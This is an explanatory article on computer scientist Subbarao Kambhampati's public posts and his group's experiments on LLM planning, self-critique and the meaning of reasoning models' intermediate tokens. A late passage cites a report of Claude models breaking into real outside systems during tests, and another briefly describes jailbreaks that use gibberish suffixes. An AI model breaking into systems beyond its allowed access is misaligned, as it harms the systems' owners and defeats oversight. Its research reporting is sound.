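# Subbarao Kambhampati's public commentary on AI as @rao2z

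## Who writes as @rao2z, and how does he write?

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer science professor at Arizona State University who once led the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. As @rao2z on X, he disputes claims that language models can reason, plan or think, often by posting test results from his research group and often with a joke.

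He comes from Peddapuram in Andhra Pradesh, India, and studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras. He told Analytics India Magazine that a student project on speech recognition drew him into AI when people around him thought databases more exciting. He earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland in 1989 with a dissertation on how planning programs can reuse and modify old plans, and has taught at Arizona State University since 1991. He was AAAI's president from 2016 to 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery made him a fellow for his work on automated planning and on "human-aware" AI, according to ASU News' *ASU engineering professor elected as ACM Fellow* (2019). Human-aware systems work alongside people and can explain their decisions to them. Arizona State lists the @rao2z handle on his official profile, so he posts under his own name and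 as a professor there.

His field partly explains his criticism of language models. Planning researchers usually start from a full description of the available actions and want a program whose plans are guaranteed to be correct, so they see little value in a plan that only looks right.

### The ideas behind the posts

A large language model (LLM) learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It answers a question by producing one token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval, meaning that the model produces text resembling what it learned from, with no guarantee that the text is correct. He infers that a user can't judge how hard a question is from how fluently an LLM answers it. The model takes about the same time over each token whether the question is trivial or undecidable (no program could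 answer every case of it).

Classical planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given start to a given goal, when the planner knows the effects of every action. The standard toy version is Blocks World, in which a hand restacks blocks one at a time. In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, the slides for an April talk, Kambhampati (2024) worked through a case with four colored blocks. The blue block starts on the orange one, the red and yellow blocks are on the table, and the goal is to put orange on blue. The hand can lift a block only if nothing sits on it. A correct four-step plan is to unstack blue from orange, put blue down, pick up orange, and stack orange on blue.

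An external verifier is a separate program or person that checks such an answer. For Blocks World, a simple program can go through the plan one action at a time, check that the rules allow each action in the current arrangement, update the arrangement, and compare the final result with the goal. A plan that began by picking up the orange block would fail at once, because the blue block is on top of it. This checking requires no skill with language, and the verdict is correct if the program's rules are correct. Kambhampati repeatedly distinguishes guessing a plan, which LLMs do readily, from certifying one.

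"Large reasoning model" (LRM) is his usual term for an LLM that has learned to write a long working text before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the examples he discusses most. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1. The company started with an ordinary LLM and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several attempts at each question, each with working text followed by a marked final answer. The training program scored the attempts on the final answer alone and adjusted the model to make the successful ones more likely, then repeated the process many times. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

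Kambhampati prefers to call the working text "intermediate tokens" because the usual names, "chain of thought" and "reasoning trace", imply that the text records thinking. He and his coauthors point out that R1 generates these tokens exactly as any LLM generates any token, and that the scoring did not depend on whether the working text made sense. His objection to anthropomorphization, which means describing a machine in terms that imply a human mind, appears in most of what he has posted since late 2024.

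### The account and its readers

The posts have had at least one prominent reader, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. On October 23, 2023, when Kambhampati (2023) answered the replies to a thread about GPT-4, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told his own readers that anyone expecting bigger language models to approach human-level AI "*must* read this".

Kambhampati (2025) also posts on Bluesky, where he mixes technical argument about language models with lecture announcements, paper acceptances, thanks for an award, and a New Year's greeting from the temples at Ellora.

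Kambhampati treats posting as part of his teaching. He describes himself in his profile as "Here to tweach #AI", with "tweach" a blend of "tweet" and "teach". AAAI gave him its Patrick H. Winston award for outstanding educators in 2025.

### Sunday Harangues

Kambhampati calls his long weekend posts about AI Sunday Harangues and tags them #SundayHarangue. On December 29, 2024, he published a list of that year's sixteen harangues, most of which had first appeared on Twitter. They don't always appear on Sundays. He posted a "Special Turing edition" on Friday, March 7, 2025, two days after two pioneers of reinforcement learning won the Turing Award. It was about LLM researchers' habit of dressing up simple ideas as reinforcement learning. He wrote "yes, we're back!" when the series resumed on July 13, 2025, after a couple of months' break.

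He usually posts the full text on X. On Bluesky he posts a headline or a paragraph with a link back to X, and sometimes a second link to a copy on LinkedIn. A harangue may later become a talk, and then a paper. For example, on April 13, 2025, he described *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, an invited commentary for the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*, as "a written version of my recent talks (and #SundayHarangues)".

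Some passages in the commentary can be traced to earlier discussions and posts. In early February 2025, his group spent three hours of a Friday meeting on the mathematical setup that DeepSeek had used to train R1. He posted a summary within days, and a footnote in the commentary links to a post on that setup. On March 16 he posted that three popular ways of improving reasoning models were all "just compiling the verifier signal into the LLM". He meant that each uses a checker's verdicts to make the model more likely to guess right in fewer tries. A month later, he devoted a section of the commentary to the same idea, with citations and a remark attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about moving the testing of answers into the process of generating them.

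Four of the commentary's footnotes cite his own posts on X. The oldest, from September 2024, is his first guess at how o1 worked. Another is cited for the experimental claim that models which imitate the steps of a search program often write invalid steps and still reach the right answer. In April 2025, that citation led the journal's readers to a post on X, and his group did not announce a fuller study of whether intermediate tokens need to mean anything until May 21. The evidence has to come from the experiments, because the posts and the commentary make the same argument in rougher and more polished forms, and agreement between them adds none.

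### Jokes with results in them

Kambhampati's humor predates the debate over LLMs. On his university home page, he writes that he began at Arizona State as "a quarter professor", rose to half and then to full, and now hopes to become two professors. The same page has a counter for the "Visitor number since yesterday".

On X and Bluesky, and in his talks, the jokes tend to carry a point about AI:

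- On April 26, 2024 he opened the talk with the four blocks by rewriting Mark Antony's funeral speech from *Julius Caesar*: "I come to leverage LLMs, not to lament them".
- On January 8, 2025 he imitated a breathless announcement, "2025 IS GOING TO BE A HUGE YEAR FOR AI AGENTS!!!", and followed it with news of a great book on agents. The book was the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which students have used for decades.
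- On February 17, 2025 he began a harangue "No, Virginia, those Rorschach musings by LRMs", reversing a famous newspaper editorial that assured a child of Santa Claus's existence. Rorschach's inkblots show people whatever they bring to them, which is what he thinks happens when users read a model's working text. (Three weeks later he was proposing "Large Mumbling Models" as a better name for LRMs.)
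- On May 5, 2025 he wrote "It ain't 'The Bitter Lesson' if you are in the loop", in reply to people who credit LLMs to Richard Sutton's principle that raw computation beats human knowledge. People choose the training data, so human knowledge is still going in.

A longer joke in the talk makes a serious criticism of research practice. In the joke, old-fashioned AI solves a Blocks World problem by taking the rules, getting a search program and running it. In the modern method, which he calls "LLaMAI" after Meta's Llama models, the researcher also takes the rules and gets the search program, but then runs it on a trillion problems, trains an LLM on the solutions, and asks the LLM to guess the answer to the original problem. If the guess is right, the researcher writes a conference paper about the value of synthetic data. His point is that the search program could have solved the problem at the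 second step, with a guarantee of correctness. This argument works well for Blocks World but is much weaker for problems that nobody can state precisely enough to give to a search program, which the joke leaves out.

In a post from September 22, 2023, Kambhampati combined a joke, a result and a qualification. New Savanna's *better at chess still sucks at planning* (2023) reproduces the text. OpenAI had just released a version of GPT-3.5 that completes text instead of chatting, and its chess impressed users. Kambhampati wrote that his students had tested whether it "got better at, you know, planning", and answered "Nope". He joked that human feedback had not destroyed the model's planning sparks, since "it apparently had none to begin with", and added a sweating, grinning emoji.

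"Sparks" in the punchline refers to a March 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Human feedback is a late stage of training that uses people's ratings to make a model better at conversation. One possible explanation for poor planning was that this stage had spoiled an ability the model already had. If so, a version less tuned for conversation should plan better. The students found that it didn't, so the joke is also the conclusion of their experiment.

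The qualification is the word "apparently", which is not much for a finding about one model and one kind of task. Ten days earlier, he had given a fuller view in a blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery, writing that LLMs are excellent at generating ideas and can help with planning as long as people or sound programs do the checking. Threads also give him more room. In his April 5 thread on GPT-4, which ends with nods to *Good Will Hunting* and *The Matrix*, Kambhampati (2023) uses a whole post to concede that the model's guesses may be useful. But single posts spread more easily than threads, and someone who saw only the September joke would think him more skeptical than he is. He seems aware of this impression. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he denied being negative and said he only sounds that way because everyone else is "way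 too positive". He also replied "We are in wondrous times" when asked about an OpenAI model's solution of a famous open problem in mathematics.

### Experts and cheerleaders

His irritation with other people's posts is part of why he writes his own. After word leaked in late 2023 of Q*, an unreleased OpenAI model, he complained in an interview with Analytics India Magazine that everybody now considers themselves an AI expert. He said that X and LinkedIn were full of LLM cheerleaders, and that when he opens LinkedIn he finds everyone talking about LLMs and advertising a focus on responsible AI. He described a conference where 40 people discussed AI and only one had ever written a research paper. He said AI had become the new classic, in Mark Twain's sense of a book that everybody wants to have read and nobody wants to read.

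There is some gatekeeping in this, and a joke in the same interview about biology as a refuge for people who cannot do mathematics is unkind to biologists as well as to its real target, the new experts on AI ethics. But his remedy is modest. He wants people who build AI systems to take an introductory course and learn the whole range of techniques before starting on deep learning. The mock headline about agents also directed readers to such a course. He does not think everyone else needs it, any more than people who use electricity need to study electricity.

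The interview is a less reliable guide to his technical views. In it he appears to say that LLMs "can do planning and reasoning, but not idea generation from scratch". That is the opposite of what he had published that September and of nearly everything he has posted since, so the most likely explanation is that he misspoke or was transcribed incorrectly.

He is more concerned with peer-reviewed papers than with influencers. In the September 2023 blog post, which New Savanna excerpts, he wrote that one can dismiss "hype-fueled social media influencers", startup founders and investors, but he found it hard to ignore similar claims in peer-reviewed papers at top conferences. In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that the general mindset of claiming abilities for AI now, because the claims might eventually come true, is "not science" but "investment".

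## Why did he say that language models cannot plan or check their own work?

The peer-reviewed claims that bothered him also led his group to start testing the models. By 2022, LLMs were being described in papers as "zero-shot reasoners", meaning they could reason through a problem without first seeing a worked example. Kambhampati recalled in his September 2023 column for Communications of the ACM that most of the evidence was still anecdotal at the time. In the summer of 2022, his group ran GPT-3 on problems like those in the International Planning Competition, where planning programs compete. The tests became PlanBench, which covers several kinds of planning. Its best-known part is a fixed set of 600 Blocks World problems with three to five blocks, which the group has given to one model after another.

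### The thread of April 5, 2023

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many people on X talked about "sparks" of general intelligence. Kambhampati (2023) replied on April 5 with nine posts. He asked whether readers were afraid of GPT-4 "going rogue and killing y'all", and told them not to worry. Any simple planning problem of a few steps, he said, would snuff out the spark. He reported that GPT-4 solved roughly 30% of the Blocks World problems, up from roughly 5% for LLMs about a year earlier.

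He was suspicious of the rise because the group had published its tests on GitHub, so OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 on them. Such benchmark contamination can raise a model's score without improving its planning. Karthik Valmeekam, a member of the group, therefore replaced the words in the problems with unrelated ones. GPT-4's success rate fell to about 3%, while conventional planners still got 100%.

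Kambhampati's slides for a 2024 tutorial, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, show the plain and disguised rules side by side. In Obfuscated Blocks World (the group calls it Mystery Blocksworld), picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", putting down becomes "succumb" and stacking becomes "overcome". The facts are also renamed. "Craves" means that one block is on another, "province" that nothing is on top of a block, "planet" that a block is on the table, "pain" that the hand is holding a block, and "harmony" that the hand is empty.

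Take the earlier problem with the blue block on the orange one, where the goal is to put orange on blue. If orange is object A and blue is object B, the four-step plan looks like this:

| Plain plan | Disguised plan | Facts that must hold first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unstack blue from orange | Feast B from A | B craves A, province B, harmony |
| Put blue down | Succumb B | Pain B |
| Pick up orange | Attack A | Province A, planet A, harmony |
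| Stack orange on blue | Overcome A from B | Province B, pain A |

The prompt gives every rule, including which facts each action makes true or false, but never mentions blocks. Feasting B from A, for example, makes "pain B" and "province A" true, which allows the next two steps. Someone who followed the rules mechanically could reach the goal, "A craves B", without guessing what the words stood for.

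He read the drop as evidence of approximate retrieval. A planning program treats "pick up" and "attack" as arbitrary labels, and the logic of the problem is the same with either. Changing the words should have made little difference if GPT-4 was working from the rules in the prompt, but it would have removed most of the material GPT-4 relied on if it was producing text that resembled the many discussions of stacking blocks on the web. In the column he compared the problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear it had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

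*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported the full results. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 plain problems and 26 of the disguised ones. With no example, it solved 210 plain problems and 1 disguised one. Words like "attack" have ordinary meanings that could mislead a model, so the group also tried random strings of characters. GPT-4 solved 12 of those problems with an example and none without. Asking it to write out the state of the blocks after every action barely helped on the plain problems, of which it solved 214.

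A later test strengthens the case. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report giving GPT-4 the translation from the disguised words back to the plain ones. LLMs translate well, so a model that could combine translation with planning should have scored nearly as well as it did on the plain-worded problems, but GPT-4 scored 10%.

All this is good evidence that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar wording, but weaker evidence about what it was doing when it got a plain problem right. The group also found that 39 of 50 people solved a plain problem, but did not measure how far people's scores would fall when the problem was disguised by changing "pick up" to "attack".

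In the seventh post, Kambhampati limited the claim to LLMs planning on their own and conceded that their guesses could help a sound planner or a person. The group's experiments support this too. Valmeekam and colleagues used GPT-4's plans as first drafts for LPG, a conventional planner that repairs a draft until it works. On Blocks World, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps from GPT-4's draft, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. When the words were disguised, GPT-4's drafts were no better than an empty plan.

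### Can a model correct itself?

Kambhampati saw no reason for an LLM's criticisms of its answers to be better than its first guesses. Many researchers hoped that LLMs could fix bad guesses by reviewing them, since computer science shows that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. Kambhampati replied that this applies only to procedures that actually solve or check the problem, and that an LLM does neither because it retrieves approximately.

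In October 2023 he posted a thread about two papers that tested this. The first, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), used 100 Blocks World problems. One copy of GPT-4 wrote a plan and another judged it. If the second copy found fault, the first received its comments and tried again, up to 15 times. For comparison, the researchers replaced the second copy with VAL, a standard program for checking plans. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in a single attempt, 55 when it judged its own plans, and 88 when VAL judged them.

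According to the abstract, self-critique "appears to diminish" performance. That is true compared with using VAL, but GPT-4 did better with self-critique than with no review. The researchers note that the extra attempts might explain the gain. The more damaging result is that GPT-4, acting as a judge, approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong.

The second paper, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), tested GPT-4 on graph coloring. The task is to color a set of linked points with only a few colors so that no two linked points share a color. Checking an answer only requires going through the links one at a time. On 100 graphs with 10 to 17 points, GPT-4 got 16 right in one attempt and only 1 right when it reviewed its own answers. In 40 of the self-review runs, it produced a correct coloring along the way but never recognized one as correct. Usually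 it reported a clash between points that weren't linked.

With a correct external verifier, the score rose to about 40. It hardly changed whether the verifier listed every mistake or just told GPT-4 to try again. Asking for 15 separate answers and letting the verifier pick a correct one worked equally well. So on this task the criticism itself added little, and the benefit came from more guesses and a reliable way to choose among them.

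GPT-4 made opposite errors on the two tasks, approving nearly every plan and rejecting nearly every coloring. This fits Kambhampati's view that its verdicts had little to do with the answers it was checking. But both experiments used only GPT-4, and neither involved much effort to teach it how to check.

On October 23 Kambhampati (2023) wrote that the thread had "apparently resonated with a lot of folks", and posted a long response to issues people had raised in replies and quote posts. LeCun endorsed it the same day and predicted that neither larger models nor more training data would fix the weakness in reasoning and planning.

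### A guesser and a checker

Kambhampati's proposal for using LLMs in planning, LLM-Modulo, follows from these experiments. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the LLM proposes a plan for a problem and a set of critics, each responsible for one aspect of the plan, checks it for faults. Any faults go back to the LLM in a new prompt, and the loop ends when the critics find no more. The LLM can also translate between formats, help a user fill in a vague request, or draft the rules of a domain for an expert to correct.

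The critics have to be external and, where possible, automatic. Kambhampati worries about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. A person who knows the answer and keeps telling an LLM to think again may be doing the planning for it without noticing.

The group had already tried a simple version in 2023, in which GPT-4 proposed plans and VAL checked them. They chose problems that GPT-4 had failed, 50 of each kind, and allowed 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocks World problems and 35 of the problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, but only 5 of the disguised Blocks World problems.

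If the verifier's rules are right, the design lets no faulty plan through, but it may not produce a plan at all, because the LLM may never guess a good one. Someone also has to build the verifier, which is easy for block puzzles but hard for a wedding, where much of what makes a plan good is never written down. So the proposal works best in areas where conventional planners were already strong, although Kambhampati and his co-authors hope that LLMs will extend it to more areas by helping to write the rules.

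### Reasoning models take the tests

The 2023 scores are out of date. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved nearly all of the plain Blocks World problems, and DeepSeek's R1 did slightly better a few months later. On January 21, 2025, Kambhampati posted R1's PlanBench results, credited Valmeekam with the testing, and linked to an explanatory thread on X. The table combines the 2023 GPT-4 results with later scores from *LLMs and Planning*, the group's public code repository. None of the prompts used for these results included a worked example.

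| Model | Plain | Disguised words | Random strings | Longer plain problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% | not listed |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | 23.6% |
| R1 | 99.1% | 43.3% | 25.8% | 53.6% |

Kambhampati and his coauthors called o1's result a "quantum improvement" and wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", whereas earlier LLMs were approximate retrievers. This was a change of view, but it also protected his old claim about LLMs, since a success by an LRM no longer counted against it. That distinction is weak, because by his own account R1 produces its tokens in the same way as any LLM.

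The group still found weaknesses in o1-preview. When they gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. The journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), added that other methods could match o1 at the same cost per answer, and that o1 performed better inside a larger system.

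In his harangue of March 16, 2025, Kambhampati attributed the progress to compiling the verifier signal into the LLM through test-time scaling, post-training and distillation. Test-time scaling uses more computation on each answer, and a verifier can help by choosing among several attempts. Post-training includes the reinforcement learning that produced R1. In distillation, one model learns from another's solutions, which a verifier may have filtered. On this view, reasoning models are LLM-Modulo with the verifier moved, partly or wholly, to an earlier stage.

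This is a plausible account of where much of the improvement came from, and it explains why a model can get much better at planning and still offer no guarantee. But it doesn't show that the model can't plan. People also learn from teachers who mark their work, and we don't usually credit the teacher with every problem they solve afterwards. Kambhampati made a similar argument in his 2023 column, where he wrote that fine-tuning an LLM on solved planning problems only turns planning into retrieval. If any ability that comes from training counts as retrieval, no score could prove him wrong. A fairer test is whether the ability carries over to new, harder problems worded in unfamiliar ways.

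Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a similar test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They first compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, and later added newer Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, and the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

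Then they replaced all the names with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, about 6% fewer than before. GPT-5 dropped to 152, R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 to zero. Gemini's working text shows that it often identified a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, so memory may have helped in four of the domains. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total.

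By the standard Kambhampati set in April 2023, the general claim that LLMs can't plan by themselves has clearly failed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) calls the evaluation of GPT-5 and its contemporaries a "significant turning point" in the debate. His criticisms about cost and guarantees have held up better. The conventional planners usually need seconds on one processor, while the LLMs need clusters of specialized chips and sometimes return invalid plans. Conventional planners also still lead decisively at finding the shortest plan. LeCun's prediction may still hold in its narrow form, since Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement mainly to training aimed at reasoning.

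Even results from ordinary LLMs of 2024 are evidence against the claim about self-critique. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers gave the model the exact conditions for each action and told it to check a plan one action at a time, keeping track of the state. On the Arizona group's set of three-to-five-block problems, its success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3% without an external verifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. A smaller model, Gemma 2, did not improve on Blocks World, so the method seems to need a fairly capable model. The 2023 experiment had let GPT-4 choose the form of its criticism, which probably caused some of the failure that Kambhampati reported.

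### From "cannot plan" to "not dangerous"

The line about GPT-4 going rogue was a joke. In the September 2023 column he called it "tongue-in-cheek editorializing" and said he and his colleagues couldn't resist it at the height of the anxiety about AI and human extinction. He maintained only that GPT-4 had not shown it could produce executable plans on its own.

Still, some readers might take seriously the argument behind the joke, which is that a rogue AI would have to plan, GPT-4 can't plan, and so GPT-4 is no threat. The argument assumes that failure at Blocks World carries over to whatever a dangerous system would be doing. The disguise experiment is a reason to doubt this, since GPT-4 did much better when the words were familiar, as they are in most real tasks. The argument also assumes that the model gets no help. In Kambhampati's own experiments, a program told GPT-4 what was wrong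 with its failed Blocks World plans, and GPT-4 then solved most of those problems. An intruder in a computer network constantly gets this kind of feedback, because a command either works or returns an error.

It also assumes that a bad planner is harmless, which Kambhampati doesn't believe. In their 2024 paper on LLM-Modulo, he and his coauthors worried about the rush to build LLM agents, because "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". In his tutorial slides from that year, he explained that an agent can "blunder on" until something works if the environment is forgiving, meaning that the agent can always get back to where it was. Planning matters most where some mistakes are permanent. An agent that tries things at random on someone else's computers may be able to start again after each failure, even if it has done the owner permanent damage.

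Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes Claude models breaking into real outside systems during tests. These break-ins are reason enough not to infer safety from a low score on a planning benchmark.

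## Why does he object to calling a model's working text "thinking"?

The reasoning models that overtook his planning tests also gave Kambhampati something new to criticize. Before it answers, R1 writes pages of English dotted with "hmm", "wait" and "aha", which many readers took for a record of thought. On February 8, 2025, Kambhampati posted that he had spoken to The Washington Post about R1, and that its article accurately reflected his view of the "Rorschach nature" of the text. Nine days later, in the harangue about "Rorschach musings", he wrote that the intermediate tokens may not be reasoning traces "in any meaningful way".

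When he proposed the name "Large Mumbling Models" on March 10, Kambhampati objected that human-sounding text gives users unwarranted confidence in the model. He wrote that anyone who only wants accurate answers has no obvious reason to insist on such text. "Let RL be RL", he added, meaning that reinforcement learning should be free to find whatever text works.

He announced his group's experiments on May 21. On May 28 he posted that anthropomorphizing intermediate tokens "isn't quite a harmless fad" and linked to a longer argument. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), the final version of that argument, appeared as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

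The final paper makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Kambhampati and his coauthors write that the tokens can have a meaning people understand but don't need one, and that any such meaning may be an accident of the training data. The Decoder's *Wait a minute!* summarized the argument more strongly, as saying that the tokens lack any real semantic content. Kambhampati and his coauthors object to users treating the text as an explanation of the answer. They exempt a model's calls to outside tools, which the tool must be able to interpret, and research into how the tokens help the model itself.

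### Tokens as additions to the prompt

Kambhampati instead views intermediate tokens as additions to the prompt. He held this view before R1 appeared. On February 3, 2025, he posted an addendum about R1 for people who had heard him explain the idea in a December interview.

Since an LLM continues from all the text so far, extra text changes the odds of everything that follows. For a task T, some addition A may make a correct answer more likely:

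$$P(\text{LLM}(T + A)\ \text{solves}\ T) > P(\text{LLM}(T)\ \text{solves}\ T)$$

On this account, a reasoning model has learned to produce a helpful A for each T and then continues from both. The formula doesn't require A to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati and his coauthors point to jailbreaks, in which gibberish added to a prompt gets a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. In his interview with Quanta Magazine, he compared the process to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words barely matter. The same article describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

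He calls the idea speculative. The formula requires only that the added text help, without specifying why, so almost any text could satisfy it, whether a correct derivation or a row of dots.

The position paper also argues that "aha" means something different in R1's output than in human speech. A person says it when something has just changed in their mind. According to the paper, R1 has no such hidden state, and its next step differs from the previous one only because "aha" is now part of the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) draws a different conclusion from the same fact. Since the model's computation begins afresh with each token, the paper infers that the tokens carry the state of a longer computation from one step to the next. It agrees that nobody should read the tokens as ordinary English, but argues that they help compute the answer, which is more than jogging a memory.

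### Search traces from the wrong maze

Natural language is too ambiguous for anyone to check every step of R1's output. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task where a program could check every step (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*).

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search program, A\*, solved each maze first. It keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest total of two numbers, the steps from the start and the estimated steps left to the goal. The researchers had it write a line whenever it added a cell to the list ("create") or finished with one ("close"), recording the cell's coordinates and both numbers. This log, called the search trace, served as the intermediate tokens.

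They took the design of a small Qwen model, cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens and its size to about 380 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and started it from random values. The models had therefore never seen English. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes in one of three ways:

- **Solution only:** the maze, then the correct path.
- **Correct traces:** the maze, its search trace, then the correct path.
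- **Swapped traces:** the maze, the search trace of some other maze, then the correct path for the original maze.

The researchers trained some models on corridor mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm, and others on grids with randomly placed walls, in the style of an earlier project called Searchformer. They then tested every model on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

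| Training mazes and text | Wilson corridors | Kruskal corridors | Depth-first corridors | Caves | Random walls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson, solution only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

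Writing a trace before the path helped a great deal, and it helped about as much, or more, when the trace came from another maze. The models trained on these swapped traces wrote traces that didn't fit the maze they were solving. A checking program found none of these traces valid, even when the path that followed was correct. For models trained on random-wall mazes, the advantage of swapped traces appeared again in a second run from different starting values.

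Mixing the two kinds of trace gave worse results than using either alone. Valmeekam and his coauthors infer that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training text, whether or not the text is correct.

Reinforcement learning on the final answers alone, as in R1's training, then widened the gap between how often the answers were correct and how often the traces were valid. The model trained on random walls with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own type of maze, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model with swapped traces reached 99.5% on Wilson mazes without writing any valid traces.

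The paper claims that a valid trace is not a reliable sign of a correct answer, since models sometimes reach correct answers after invalid traces. For the Wilson model with correct traces, though, 97.7% of correct answers on Wilson mazes followed a valid trace, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. The link was less consistent on harder problems. In a separate test with less training data, the model solved only 16.2% of the hardest mazes, and 51.8% of those correct answers followed a valid trace.

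### From small models to commercial ones

The maze experiment refutes the common inference that intermediate tokens must be valid reasoning if they improve the answers, since the tokens there improved the answers but were about the wrong maze. It doesn't follow that a commercial model's tokens are equally meaningless. Unlike the maze models, which had no training in language, a commercial model is trained on a vast amount of human argument, in which a sentence beginning "therefore" is usually related to the sentence before it.

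An appendix to the same paper reports an experiment closer to the commercial case, with results less favorable to Kambhampati. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search traces written out in English. This time the model did better with correct traces than with swapped ones on all five types of maze. On depth-first mazes, it scored 78.2% with no trace, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. It did worse with swapped traces than with no trace on four of the five types.

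Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the main experiment, but that is true only in that the model with swapped traces did far better than one with no maze training. They add that Qwen may have been trained on mazes before the experiment. That would explain why it did so well without traces, but not why correct traces helped and swapped ones didn't.

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a conflicting study from the group, in which Llama and Qwen models were trained to answer questions in smaller steps, and those trained on incorrect steps did better than those trained on correct ones. So the evidence is mixed for models already trained on language, and the result may depend on the task. The findings are also hard to extend to the leading commercial systems, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release their models' raw intermediate tokens.

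### Is longer text harder thinking?

When R1's working text grew longer during training, DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Other researchers then tried to make models more efficient by shortening the text. In his post of September 10, 2025, Kambhampati called this a "cottage industry" and asked whether the length reflected the difficulty of the problem or was "more performative".

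In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod, Stechly and colleagues tested this with a model trained on Wilson mazes, measuring difficulty by the number of operations A\* needed. One test used 100 grids with no walls, where the model only had to give a path to the goal. It solved 5 of them, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. They attribute the length to how far a problem is from the training data, as Kambhampati had already argued in his harangue of July 13.

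The fuller figures in *Beyond Semantics* allow a milder reading, that trace length tracked difficulty only on the kind of maze the model could solve. On Wilson mazes, ranking the problems by trace length gave almost the same order as ranking them by difficulty, with a correlation of 0.98 out of a possible 1. On random-wall mazes, none of which this model solved, the correlation was 0.02. That is still a good reason not to use length as a general measure of effort.

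His group also has a simpler explanation for why R1's text grew longer. R1's training spread the reward for a correct final answer evenly over all the tokens, and the group found in its analysis that this itself encourages longer output.

### What harm does the word do?

Kambhampati's first worry is about users. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a model's answers that they had no way to check. Some people also saw the intermediate tokens, a summary of them, or an explanation the model wrote afterwards. The tokens and the later explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The position paper reports the same effect for summaries, which are what most companies show.

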